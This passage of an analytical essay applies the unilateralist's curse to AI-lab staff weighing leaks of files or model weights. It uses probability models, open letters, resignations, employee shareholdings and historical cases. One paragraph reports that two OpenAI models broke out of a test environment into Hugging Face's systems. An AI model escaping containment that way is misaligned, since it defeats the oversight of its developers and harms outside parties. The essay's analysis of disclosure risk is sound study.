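Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that the sample may make disclosure look more common than it is, because all three secrets came out and nobody can count the ones that never did. Grimes accepts that this could bias the estimate but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. Nobody can check whether they do, because the size of the bias depends on the secrets that never came out. Hagen also relays an objection from the philosopher M Dentith that the people who exposed the three secrets had not taken part in them. This matters much less for the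 unilateralist's curse than for a theory about conspirators, because N in the curse includes anyone able to disclose.

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the same rate, converted to a weekly figure. It adds no new data on leaks, so it does not count as a second estimate.

In the formula, p is the chance that a well-meaning person overrates a harmful step. Even a perfect estimate of Grimes's rate would not measure that chance. He counts accidental disclosures as well as deliberate ones, whatever the motive. His rate is also lower because some people who wanted to speak stayed silent, as they feared the consequences.

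Under the normal curve, the Tuskegee study's four-in-a-million chance of exposure per person per year corresponds to a step worth about −4.5. Yet exposing the study was plainly good, and the formula implies that anyone considering a good step takes it more than half the time. The gap remains even if most of the people counted didn't know about the study. If only 30 had known, each would have had a chance of about one in a thousand per year of exposing it, which corresponds to a step worth −3.1. Information about the study was available in medical journals throughout. Something other than a careful estimate of the public good delayed its exposure for 25 years.

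## Checking whether staff judge independently

The risks calculated so far, such as a 74% chance that at least one of 1,000 people takes a step worth −3, assume that each person's errors are independent of everyone else's. Lab staff read the same documents, often have similar training, and talk to one another every day, so their errors are probably alike. This correlation makes it less likely that anyone takes a harmful step, because a group of like-minded people contains fewer extreme opinions than a group of strangers. But it also means that when they do make a mistake, many of them make the same one.

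### Shared evidence and copying

Suppose that 60 people read the alarming test results and the test itself was faulty. Even if they never discuss it, all 60 will overrate the value of releasing the file, and for the same reason. Shared training can do the same, since people who have learned to expect danger from AI will tend to read an ambiguous result as a warning. Staff also carry assumptions from one company to the next, so the errors of people at rival labs may be correlated too. (Accurate evidence, if everyone sees it, makes their errors smaller. Only the misleading part of what they share causes trouble.)

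People also come to make similar errors when they copy or persuade one another. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from one guru. A headcount would show a large majority, although only one person in that majority had thought about the question. The commenter adds that agreement among forecasters who rarely agree should make us more confident than agreement among people who think alike.

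How copying affects the risk depends on whose opinion spreads. If 1,000 people all adopt the view of a colleague picked at random, the chance that anyone takes a step worth −3 drops to that of a single person, 0.1%. If they adopt the view of the most enthusiastic colleague, the chance stays at 74%, but whenever that colleague wants to act, all 1,000 do. An employee who wants to leak something has a reason to look for allies, while one who has decided against it can go back to work without persuading anyone. Copying may therefore spread the case for acting more than the case against.

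Copying is easier to detect than shared evidence. An employee can ask colleagues when they formed their view and who they had talked to by then. To detect a mistake that came from the evidence itself, the employee needs someone who has seen different evidence.

### A model with one shared error

Statisticians often describe correlated errors with a one-factor model, which splits each person's error into a part that everyone shares and a private part:

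error = √ρ × shared part + √(1−ρ) × private part

Both parts follow a normal curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the private parts are independent of each other and of the shared part. The square roots keep the standard deviation of the total error at one. The correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance that comes from the shared part. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent, and at ρ = 1 everyone makes the same error.

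To find the chance that someone acts, first suppose that the shared part has a known value, z. Only the private parts still vary, and they are independent, so the original formula works again. The chance that one given person acts is

p(z) = 1 − F((−V* − √ρ × z) / √(1−ρ))

and the chance that at least one of N people acts is 1 − (1 − p(z))^N. The second step is to average this result over all values of z, giving each value the weight it has under the normal curve.

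For a step worth −3 with ρ = 0.5, the expression inside F is 4.24 − z, where z is the shared part of the error. If z is 0, a person acts only if their private part exceeds 4.24, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 people has one that large is 1%. If z is 1, a private part above 3.24 is enough, and the chance is 45%. If z is 2, someone almost certainly acts. But z exceeds 1 only 16% of the time, and the chance averaged over all values of z is 17%, compared with 74% for independent errors. With 10,000 people, the correlation lowers the chance from nearly 100% to 35%.

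Nobody has measured ρ for lab staff, and the result depends heavily on it. For the same step and 1,000 people, the chance is 42% if ρ is 0.2 and 4% if ρ is 0.8. Copies of one AI model that all read the same file would probably have a ρ close to 1, so a lab that counts its AI agents as insiders should not treat 1,000 copies as 1,000 separate judges.

These comparisons hold the total size of each person's error fixed. A shared mistake that adds to the errors people already make raises the risk. If 1,000 people with independent errors consider a step worth −4, there is a 3% chance that someone acts. If a misleading document then adds a shared error as large as their private ones, the chance rises to 24%. So before concluding that correlation makes a lab safer, we need to know whether shared mistakes replace the staff's individual mistakes or add to them.

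### Why an effective headcount misleads

There is a well-known shortcut for correlated data, which replaces N by an effective number of independent people:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This correction is right for an average. With ρ = 0.5, the average of 1,000 estimates is no more accurate than the average of two independent ones, because averaging removes the private errors but not the shared one.

The unilateralist's curse depends on the highest estimate, however, and some of the 1,000 private errors will still be very high. Someone would take a step worth −3 only 0.3% of the time in a group of two independent people, but 17% of the time among the 1,000, which is the same risk as about 140 independent people would produce. The shortcut also treats 10,000 people as equivalent to two, when they are as risky as about 320 independent people.

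No single number can replace the shortcut, because the equivalent group depends on how harmful the step is. The table covers 1,000 people.

| True value of the step | Chance that someone acts, independent errors | Chance that someone acts, ρ = 0.5 | Independent people who would pose the same risk as at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | nearly 100% | 96% | 18 |
| −2 | nearly 100% | 65% | 46 |
| −3 | 74% | 17% | 140 |
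| −4 | 3% | 1% | 380 |

Correlation between employees' judgments makes little difference to whether somebody takes the mildest steps, since somebody probably will anyway. The argument that "we all think alike here, so there are really only a couple of us" is therefore not a good reason for an employee to ignore the curse.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Correlation between people's errors (ρ) does not change the average number who want to act, which is 1.35 for a step worth −3 and 1,000 people. If errors are independent, typically one or two people want to act. With ρ = 0.5, usually nobody does, but when anyone does, the average is about eight people. The chance that ten or more want to act is about 3% with ρ = 0.5, compared with less than two in a million with independent errors. When many people want to act at once, a lab achieves little by talking one of them out of it or removing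 one person's access.

Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of having several people who could take a good step. If five people can each take a step worth +1, the chance that all of them wrongly hold back is 0.01% when their errors are independent and about 1.5% when ρ = 0.5.

The natural safeguard is to ask colleagues, but this reveals only the mistakes they don't share. If everyone's errors were independent, an employee who averaged their own estimate with those of ten colleagues would cut the typical error from 1 to 0.3. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the typical error falls only to 0.74, and it can't fall below 0.71 however many people the employee asks.

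That may still be enough to prevent a very harmful act. When at least one of 1,000 people would take a step worth −3, the average colleague puts its value at about −2, which is too high but still clearly negative. Colleagues are more likely to approve a less harmful step. A very large group voting on a step worth −1 almost never approves it when errors are independent, but approves it 8% of the time when ρ = 0.5. Bostrom and colleagues say that the vote they propose reduces a bias in the group only if people's biases are at least partly independent.

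The silence of colleagues is also weaker evidence if they share a source of error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses game theory to show that a rational person would allow for that silence before acting, much as a careful bidder allows for rivals' lower bids. The proof assumes that each person gets an independent signal, and a commenter on the piece objects that the result "goes out the window" without that assumption. If 50 colleagues stay silent because they all trust the same reassuring memo, their silence reflects only the opinion of whoever wrote the memo.

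We can't infer ρ from how much colleagues disagree, either. A shared error moves everyone's estimate by the same amount, so the gaps between estimates don't change. If estimates vary widely, private errors must be large (or people want different things). If they are close together, everyone may be right, or everyone may be wrong in the same way. Telling these two cases apart would require comparing the estimates with the truth, which nobody knows for an untried disclosure.

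### What "Pacing the Frontier" shows

The largest public record of what lab staff think is "Pacing the Frontier", the statement of July 28, 2026 about tools for pacing AI development. It calls for an international effort but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. That day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list with 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives a total of 1,324 a few days later.

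Trask calculated, in figures thezvi reproduces, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of July 28, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The LinkedIn headcount for Anthropic is too high, so its true share was more like 11% to 12%. Google DeepMind's share is probably too high, because the signature count includes people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security chief at Google Cloud.

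Even so, the gap between the companies is far too large to be chance. If every employee were equally likely to sign and decided separately, shares based on thousands of people would differ by a fraction of a percentage point. Something shared by staff at the same company must have influenced whether they signed. It could be their beliefs about AI, but it could also be how the statement reached them or the example their managers set. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Signing was therefore safe at either company, and some people may have followed their superiors.

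The signatories had also just seen OpenAI disclose that two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that this appears to have caused widespread alarm both inside and outside the labs. If people read too much into the incident, they probably did so at the same time, which is what the shared part of the model represents.

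The statement's wording hides how much its signatories disagree. Thezvi, who supports the statement, calls part of it "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and approves because the vagueness brought in more people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted a blunter text, complains that the public will take "emerging risks" to mean models that escape and hack companies, while signatories can take it to mean the replacement of humanity.

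Seventy of the people on akrolsmir's list left comments, which differ sharply. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks AI will most likely turn out well. Danny Sawyer of Google warns that a badly planned attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, is afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, calls the industry's current course "insane and suicidal". All five signed the same sentence, so judging by signatures alone would greatly overstate how much they agree. But people who comment may hold stronger views than the 94% who didn't, so the comments can't show how common each opinion is.

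Anonymous signatures are somewhat better evidence of private conviction than named ones, since nobody gains credit with colleagues by adding one. The saved list had 267, almost a quarter of the total. About nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed by that evening, but some may not have seen the statement, and others may have agreed with it but disliked petitions, so it would be a mistake to count them as thousands of independent votes against it.

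The statement shows that worry about the pace of AI development isn't limited to a few eccentrics, but it cannot show how many people reached that worry independently. It also doesn't show what any of them thinks of a drastic action, which is the estimate that matters for the curse. Someone who wants governments to coordinate a slowdown may be appalled by a colleague who leaks a file.

### The argument over extinction risk

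The disagreement became public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on training methods there and previously at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were caught in a race. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

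Coxon gave up more than any signatory did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, when its stock vests only after six. The resignation is therefore good evidence that one person was sincere. Dozens of people in the industry then backed Coxon in public, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), but they spoke after reading Coxon's post and one another's. A post by Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, is more informative about independence because it appeared hours before Coxon's and so can't have copied it, though both people may have been reacting to the same recent events. Clark was asking for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and was not sure.

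Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, said that concern increases with seniority. If senior people see more of the evidence, their concern should carry extra weight. But they may also have spent longer in the same social circle, or have risen at a company that favours people who take the danger seriously, and either would make their agreement weaker evidence.

Nathan Lambert, writing in the newsletter Interconnects, takes the second possibility seriously. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and argues that working inside the labs, especially Anthropic, distorts people's judgement. Lambert grants that many staff sincerely share Coxon's view, but doubts that they are a majority. If Lambert is right about the distortion, staff share an error in addition to their individual ones, and this is the kind of correlation that raises the risk.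 But Lambert is judging from outside the labs and concedes that many of these insiders have repeatedly forecast AI's abilities correctly.

Similar estimates do not prove that people reached them independently. Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% to 20% that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, so people who give the same round number may have picked up a convention.

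Surveys could in principle distinguish what staff privately think from what they say publicly, but the available ones cover AI researchers in general, most of whom do not work at frontier labs. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%. The figure rose to 10% when the question specified a loss of control over AI. The second question covered only some of the outcomes included in the first, so the wording must have affected the answers. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which 3,718 researchers said in their own words what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, with little difference between academia and industry. Both results can be true, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misuse.

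Off-the-record interviews come closer to private views. Qureshi summarises a series of them with frontier-lab researchers. Almost none of the researchers knew what to advise an ordinary 17-year-old, whatever their beliefs about AI or politics. They disagreed about much else, but they had in common that they didn't know what AI will do to society. An employee judging whether to disclose something needs some of that knowledge too.

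On this evidence, ρ is probably well above zero and well below one. Staff have the same alarming incidents in mind and influence one another, but their estimates of the danger range from slight to overwhelming. People who agree about the danger can also disagree about what to do. Hubinger and Coxon both signed the July statement and think AI could kill everyone, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Hubinger as believing that Anthropic is trying its best. The value of releasing a particular file also depends on questions such as whether a regulator would respond or a rival would benefit, and colleagues may well make independent errors about these.

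If releasing the file has a value of −2, a correlation of 0.5 between the judgments of the 73 people who have read the alarming test results would cut the chance that at least one of them releases it from 81% to 34%. The employee can't verify that correlation, but can find out which colleagues formed their opinion before people started discussing the file. The opinions of three colleagues who judged it separately are better evidence than those of thirty who heard the same alarming account.

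## Checking whether staff want the same thing

If three colleagues judged the file separately and didn't release it, their inaction is good evidence only if they were asking the same question as the employee. A colleague who thinks releasing it would do more harm than good gives the employee a reason to reconsider, but one who agrees that it would do good and just doesn't want the share price to fall does not. The employee can't tell the two apart from their behavior, because both read the file and did nothing.

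### Common and private values

Auction theorists separate the two cases. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the object is worth to them, whatever anyone else thinks of it. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) says that consumer goods that people use up come closest to this, because enjoyment is personal. Drilling rights, by contrast, have a common value. *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, points out that an oil company that saw a rival's test results would probably revise its own estimate.

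The winner's curse depends on bidders estimating a value that is the same for all of them. Someone who wins a case of wine at auction to drink at home learns only that the other bidders wanted it less, which doesn't suggest that the bid was a mistake. Similarly, a colleague's restraint is evidence that the employee is wrong only to the extent that both were estimating the same thing.

The formula for the risk that somebody acts gives the same result whether people's views of a step differ because of error or values, as long as the total spread is the same. But the source of the spread can affect who acts. Among 1,000 people, the most enthusiastic is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average view. If everyone has the same values, all of that gap is error. If values account for half of the variance, error makes up only 1.6 standard deviations of the gap on average, and if they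 account for nine-tenths, only 0.3. In that last case, the person who acts is likely to be the one with the most unusual values, not the one who made the largest error.

Most real auctions mix private and common values. A painting's value to a bidder depends partly on taste, but also on whether it is a forgery and what it will later sell for. *Competitive Bidding in Auctions with Private and Common Values* models such auctions and finds that uncertainty about the common value makes the outcome less efficient, while information from the auctioneer makes it more efficient. Good information about what a disclosure would do should have a similar effect at a lab. Employees would misjudge the consequences less, so if someone still wanted to act, their values would more likely be the reason.

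The comparison with auctions fails in one respect. When values are purely private, it is good that the highest bidder wins, because the object goes to the person who will enjoy it most. But a disclosure affects everyone, including people who would have hated the idea. An employee with unusual values may therefore be right about the facts and still impose those values on millions of others. This is a moral objection to acting alone, and employees can't answer it by lowering their estimate of the benefits to allow for error.

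### Ten colleagues who decline

Suppose the employee estimates the value of releasing the file at +1, then learns that ten colleagues have read it and declined to act. As in an example by Bostrom and colleagues, the employee starts by assuming that such steps are as likely to be good as bad, and that their true values follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of one. These assumptions lower the estimate from +1 to +0.5 and leave a 76% chance that the release would do good.

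In the first version, each of the ten declined because they judged the release harmful, and their errors were independent. The chance that all ten would judge it harmful is less than one in 100,000 if its true value is +0.5, and 18% if its true value is −1. Because their restraint is so much more likely if the release is harmful, the employee's estimate should fall to about −1.

In the second version, the ten hold shares and would have declined however good the release looked. Their restraint is therefore no evidence about the release's value, and the estimate should stay at +0.5. The table adds an intermediate case.

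| Why the ten colleagues held back | Employee's revised estimate | Chance that the release does good |
|---|---|---|
| All of them judged it harmful | −1.0 | 0.5% |
| Each had an even chance of holding back because of shares, whatever they thought of it | −0.5 | 19% |
| All of them would have held back because of their shares | +0.5 | 76% |

The intermediate case is the most realistic and the least comfortable for someone who wants to act. Even if the employee suspects that half the group is protecting its own money, the estimate still turns negative. Two colleagues who had honestly judged the release harmful would be enough to lower it to −0.2, though errors the colleagues share would weaken this effect. The employee would have to believe that almost none of them had considered the public good to disregard everyone's restraint.

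The two versions are also harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. Someone with a large stake may come to sincerely believe that a disclosure would be harmful, and would then give the same reason for opposing it as a colleague with no stake.

### How lab staff differ

Staff can test whether a disagreement is about values by asking whether it would remain if they agreed on the facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two colleagues both believe a disclosure would delay a powerful model by a year, that the delay would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000, and that two million people would die without medicines the model would have helped discover. One ten-thousandth of the eight billion people now alive is 800,000, so a colleague who counts only those people would oppose the disclosure. A colleague who also counts ten times as many people yet to be born would put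 the benefit at 8.8 million lives and support it, and neither could point to an error in the other's reasoning.

Some safety-minded staff and some who want faster progress differ in roughly this way, though they also disagree about the facts. For example, someone who thinks the chance of extinction is negligible will oppose a delay however much weight they give to future generations.

Supporters of open models, whose weights anyone can download, differ from both groups, most of all over a leak of weights. They may see a leak as wider access to something useful, while safety-minded colleagues see an irreversible danger. This disagreement also mixes facts and values. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter in favour of such models and wrote that they "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" and "enable sovereignty", according to Fortune (2026). Experts could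 in principle settle whether open models improve cybersecurity, but the worth of national independence is a question of values. Companies including Meta, Microsoft and eventually OpenAI signed the letter, but that doesn't show how many of their employees agree.

### Shares

Anthropic's staff now have a large financial stake in the company, which went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts their combined holdings at $232 billion, or an average of about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Individual holdings vary widely. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) relays estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, that up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. Fore cites another count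 that puts at least 400 employees in that last group.

Most of this wealth still depends on the share price. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Until then, someone who started with $10 million in stock and sold the full 10% would lose $900,000 if the price fell by a tenth. OpenAI's staff have had more chances to sell. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) reports that the company bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, after similar sales of $6.6 billion in 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. Someone who has sold most of their shares has less reason to protect the price, so two colleagues with the same job may have very different interests.

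There is some evidence that shares keep people quiet. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied companies accused of misstating their accounts, and found that those that gave ordinary staff more stock options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing. Posner (2016), summarising the study on a legal blog, gives the figures. The sample was 784 shareholder lawsuits at 663 companies. Where an employee blew the whistle, the company had granted options worth 1.37% of its shares during the violation, compared with 2.44% where nobody did. Existing holdings of options averaged 3.47% and 6.14%. Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options before the flotation, which is between 10% and 14% of its shares, depending on which published valuation one uses. (That total includes senior staff, so the comparison is loose.)

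The study can't show that the options caused the silence, because Call and colleagues could not observe why anyone kept quiet. They admit that other explanations are possible. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calls the evidence largely circumstantial and in several respects puzzling. Accounting fraud is also an unusually favourable case for the theory, because the lie itself props up the share price. A frightening test result might not affect a lab's share price, or investors might even take it as evidence that the lab's model is powerful.

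Owning shares doesn't make someone selfish either. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which could come to more than $100 billion. An employee with similar plans might stay silent because disclosure could lower the share price and leave less to donate. Because that employee is weighing the public good, their silence should count as some evidence against disclosure, unless the colleague considering it has already allowed for the lost donations.

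Apart from any shares they hold, people who work at a lab are not a random sample of those who understand AI. Those who think nobody should build it rarely apply, and some who come to think so resign. Bostrom and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that a poll of only those able to take an action is biased towards action, because people who decided long ago that it was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it. For disclosures at a lab, the bias is probably against action, since the staff most critical of the company are the ones who leave and lose their access. Those who remain may hold back partly because they value the company's success more than an equally well-informed outsider would.

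### The letter on military use

In early 2026 lab staff made some of their values public. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and employees of Google and OpenAI wrote an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own companies to refuse too. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures early on, almost 400 of them from Google. The total later reached nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

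The signatories worked for Anthropic's competitors, and many stood to gain if their own company took the contract that Anthropic had turned down, so the letter is decent evidence that concern for the public can outweigh loyalty to an employer. But a thousand people is less than 5% of the combined LinkedIn headcount of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and an even smaller share of Google as a whole. It is also unclear how many were expressing a value. Some may think that no machine should ever decide to kill, but others may object because today's models make mistakes, and proof that the weapons work well might change their minds.

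People can take the same side for different reasons. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) describes a court brief in which more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Anthropic against the Pentagon. The passage Nolan quotes is about American competitiveness, not surveillance or killing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over that company's own deal with the Pentagon and complained that the lines on surveillance and killing "deserved more deliberation than they got".

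The letter was also meant to show employees where their colleagues stood, which bears directly on the curse. It says that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". If many employees object to something but each assumes that the rest don't mind, their silence comes from misreading one another and is poor evidence about the step itself. Once people have signed, their colleagues no longer have to guess. More than 560 Google employees, including over 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, later signed a second letter asking the company to refuse classified military work altogether. According to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, it warned that harmful uses could otherwise happen without employees' knowledge. Neither letter shows what its signatories would think of a leak, nor does the July statement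 on pacing AI.

### The Ellsberg objection

The best-known objection to the principle of conformity concerns who gets consulted. One way to follow the principle is to imagine a vote among everyone able to take the action, and act only if a majority would be in favour. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues concede that most of the people cleared to see the papers presumably thought leaking them would not serve the common good. Ellsberg would have lost the vote, and the papers would have stayed secret.

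A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that the assumption of shared values fails here, because most of those who kept quiet were involved in the conduct the papers exposed. If so, their restraint resembles that of the ten shareholders, and Ellsberg had little reason to revise his estimate. The claim is plausible, but nobody polled the people who kept quiet. Some may have sincerely feared for soldiers or for peace negotiations, and the example shows that a few honest objectors would have mattered.

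Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection differently. They suggest that the group need not be limited to those able to act, and that if it included outsiders, many might have voted for the leak. The group could be widened on grounds of competence, to anyone able to judge the action well, or on moral grounds, to everyone the action affects. They leave open which group is right.

Outsiders cannot see the evidence. To cast an informed vote on releasing a file, the public would have to read it, and by then it would already be released. Bostrom and colleagues notice this problem when they discuss sharing information among those able to act, but they don't return to it in their reply about Ellsberg. In 1971 Ellsberg could only have guessed that the public would want the Pentagon Papers released. It is easy to say so now because the public has read them.

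Their reply works better if the vote is split into one question about values and another about consequences. Outsiders can say what they care about, such as whether they would want to know that a model had behaved dangerously in a test, even if publishing the result helped a competitor. They can't judge what a particular file would reveal or how a rival lab would respond, so people who have seen the file would estimate the consequences. This gives the public authority over values, but it doesn't entitle an employee to count the public's general wishes as votes for a specific leak.

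Widening the group can also count against acting. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three people able to take a step favour it, but almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. As with headcounts, an employee who is free to choose the group can probably find one that suits them, so it is safer to decide who counts before guessing how those people would vote.

### What the public might say

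Polls give some idea of what a wider group values. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. An Our World in Data comparison of surveys, published in November 2026, cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

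An employee who wants to reveal alarming test results could reasonably take these polls as a sign that the public would want to hear about them. The polls count against leaking model weights, since a leak would put a powerful system in more hands and could speed up development that most people already find too fast. They are weak evidence about support for disruption, because people can want slower progress and still be appalled by sabotage. The pollsters did not ask whether an employee should break the rules.

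The polls above also cover only one country, although a disclosure about a frontier model could affect people everywhere. In Ipsos' 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. An employee who imagines what "the public" wants is therefore likely to imagine what people nearby want.

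## Checking whether one act settles the outcome

Whatever the public wants, one employee can impose an outcome only if the act is decisive. In the model, the outcome happens in full once one person acts, and never happens if everyone refrains. Few real acts fit the model exactly, but the answers to three questions show how close a given act comes.

1. Does it work without anyone's help? If other people have to respond before anything happens, their judgement matters as well as the employee's.
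2. Can it be undone? If it can, a mistake costs only the harm done before someone corrects it and the effort of correcting it.
3. Would someone else have done it anyway? If so, the act changes only when the outcome arrives or who brings it about.

The model already allows for colleagues who might do the same thing, because they are part of N. An act is less decisive when someone outside that group would cause the same result, such as a rival lab about to publish the same finding. If a finding does the same damage every year and would have come out in a year anyway, releasing it now adds one year of damage. The benefit of a good disclosure shrinks in the same way, so the fact that a finding was bound to come out doesn't make a harmful disclosure good.

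### Leaks of model weights

Leaking a model's weights comes closest to fitting the unilateralist's curse, because the leaker needs no editor or official to agree. The harm still depends on what other people do with the weights, since running a large model takes expensive hardware. But the leaker cannot control who those people are, and a few with bad intentions may be enough to cause harm.

A leak is also permanent, as Meta found with LLaMA. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. Rivals could still use those techniques after the lab has replaced the leaked model with a better one.

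Leaking a model's weights brings the outcome forward by only a few weeks or months if another developer is about to publish comparable ones. If the model is well ahead of every other, nobody else can release its equal for some time, so the leak settles the outcome.

An employee who decides against a leak can reconsider next month, but a leak can't be undone. This is a reason for patience even if only one person has access to the information, so it doesn't depend on the unilateralist's curse. The reason is weaker when the harm the employee hopes to prevent is only days away.

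### Disclosures and filters

Disclosing documents usually does no good until editors, officials or courts respond, and they can filter out some of the employee's errors by declining to do so.

Suppose an editor stops 80% of harmful disclosures and 20% of good ones (both rates are invented). In the example of five people and a disclosure worth −1, there is still a 58% chance that someone sends it to the editor, but the chance that it gets published is a fifth of that, or 12%.

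| True value of the disclosure | People able to act | Chance that someone sends it | Chance that the editor publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 5 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| −1 | 5 | 58% | 12% |
| −2 | 100 | 90% | 18% |
| −3 | 1,000 | 74% | 15% |

If disclosures worth +1 and −1 are equally common, the filter raises the group's average gain from 0.21 to 0.34 per disclosure, which is what a lone decision-maker achieves without a filter. If every disclosure has to pass the editor, five people do better than one unless bad disclosures outnumber good ones by more than about 1.5 to 1. Without a filter, good disclosures had to outnumber bad ones by 2.6 to 1 for five people to do better. The filter helps the larger group because the group rarely fails to send a good disclosure and the editor catches most of the bad ones.

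If only one editor decides, the chance that a harmful disclosure gets published can't exceed that editor's 20% chance of accepting it, however many employees could send it. But an employee rejected by one editor can try another, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that one willing outlet is enough. If an employee offers a harmful file to five outlets, each with an independent 20% chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one accepts is 67%. The overall risk in the five-person example then rises from 12% to 39%, because the curse now applies to the editors.

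The editor may share the employee's error, for instance by relying on the employee's account of what an alarming test means, and so fail to catch it. Employees may also become less careful if they expect the editor to catch their mistakes. If each of the five sends the file whenever their estimate is above −1, instead of above zero, the chance that someone sends a disclosure worth −1 rises to 97%, and the chance that the editor publishes it rises from 12% to 19%.

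Once a file is public, some of the harm no longer depends on how officials respond. If it describes how a lab trains its models, rivals can use the technique as soon as they read about it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that obtained a year's worth of new techniques would gain about as much as it would by tripling its computing power. One document would seldom contain that much, but publishing it can be enough to cause harm even when any benefit depends on what other people do.

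### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

Even afterward, it is hard to tell whether someone else would have done the same. In 1979 The Progressive, a small American political magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced this together from public sources. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that exposing the secret would do more good than harm. The US government asked a court to block publication.

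The magazine argued that its material was already public, and that other countries either had it or could get it. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), federal judge Robert Warren disagreed and blocked the technical parts of the article. He said it contained ideas he could not find in public sources, and that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American explosion. Experts can miss even simple ideas for a while. Warren gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an essential step out of their equation for a nuclear chain reaction, which no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

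Warren accepted that more countries might get the hydrogen bomb eventually, but replied that "time itself may be very important". He doubted that anyone could use the article as a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner.

Warren also reasoned that a later court could correct a judge's error, but nobody could reverse a nuclear war. That is true, but Warren didn't estimate how likely the article was to lead to a war. If the mere possibility of catastrophe were enough, a court could suppress almost anything written about a dangerous technology. A lab employee who compares only the worst outcomes faces the same difficulty, because both disclosure and silence could have a small chance of ending in disaster.

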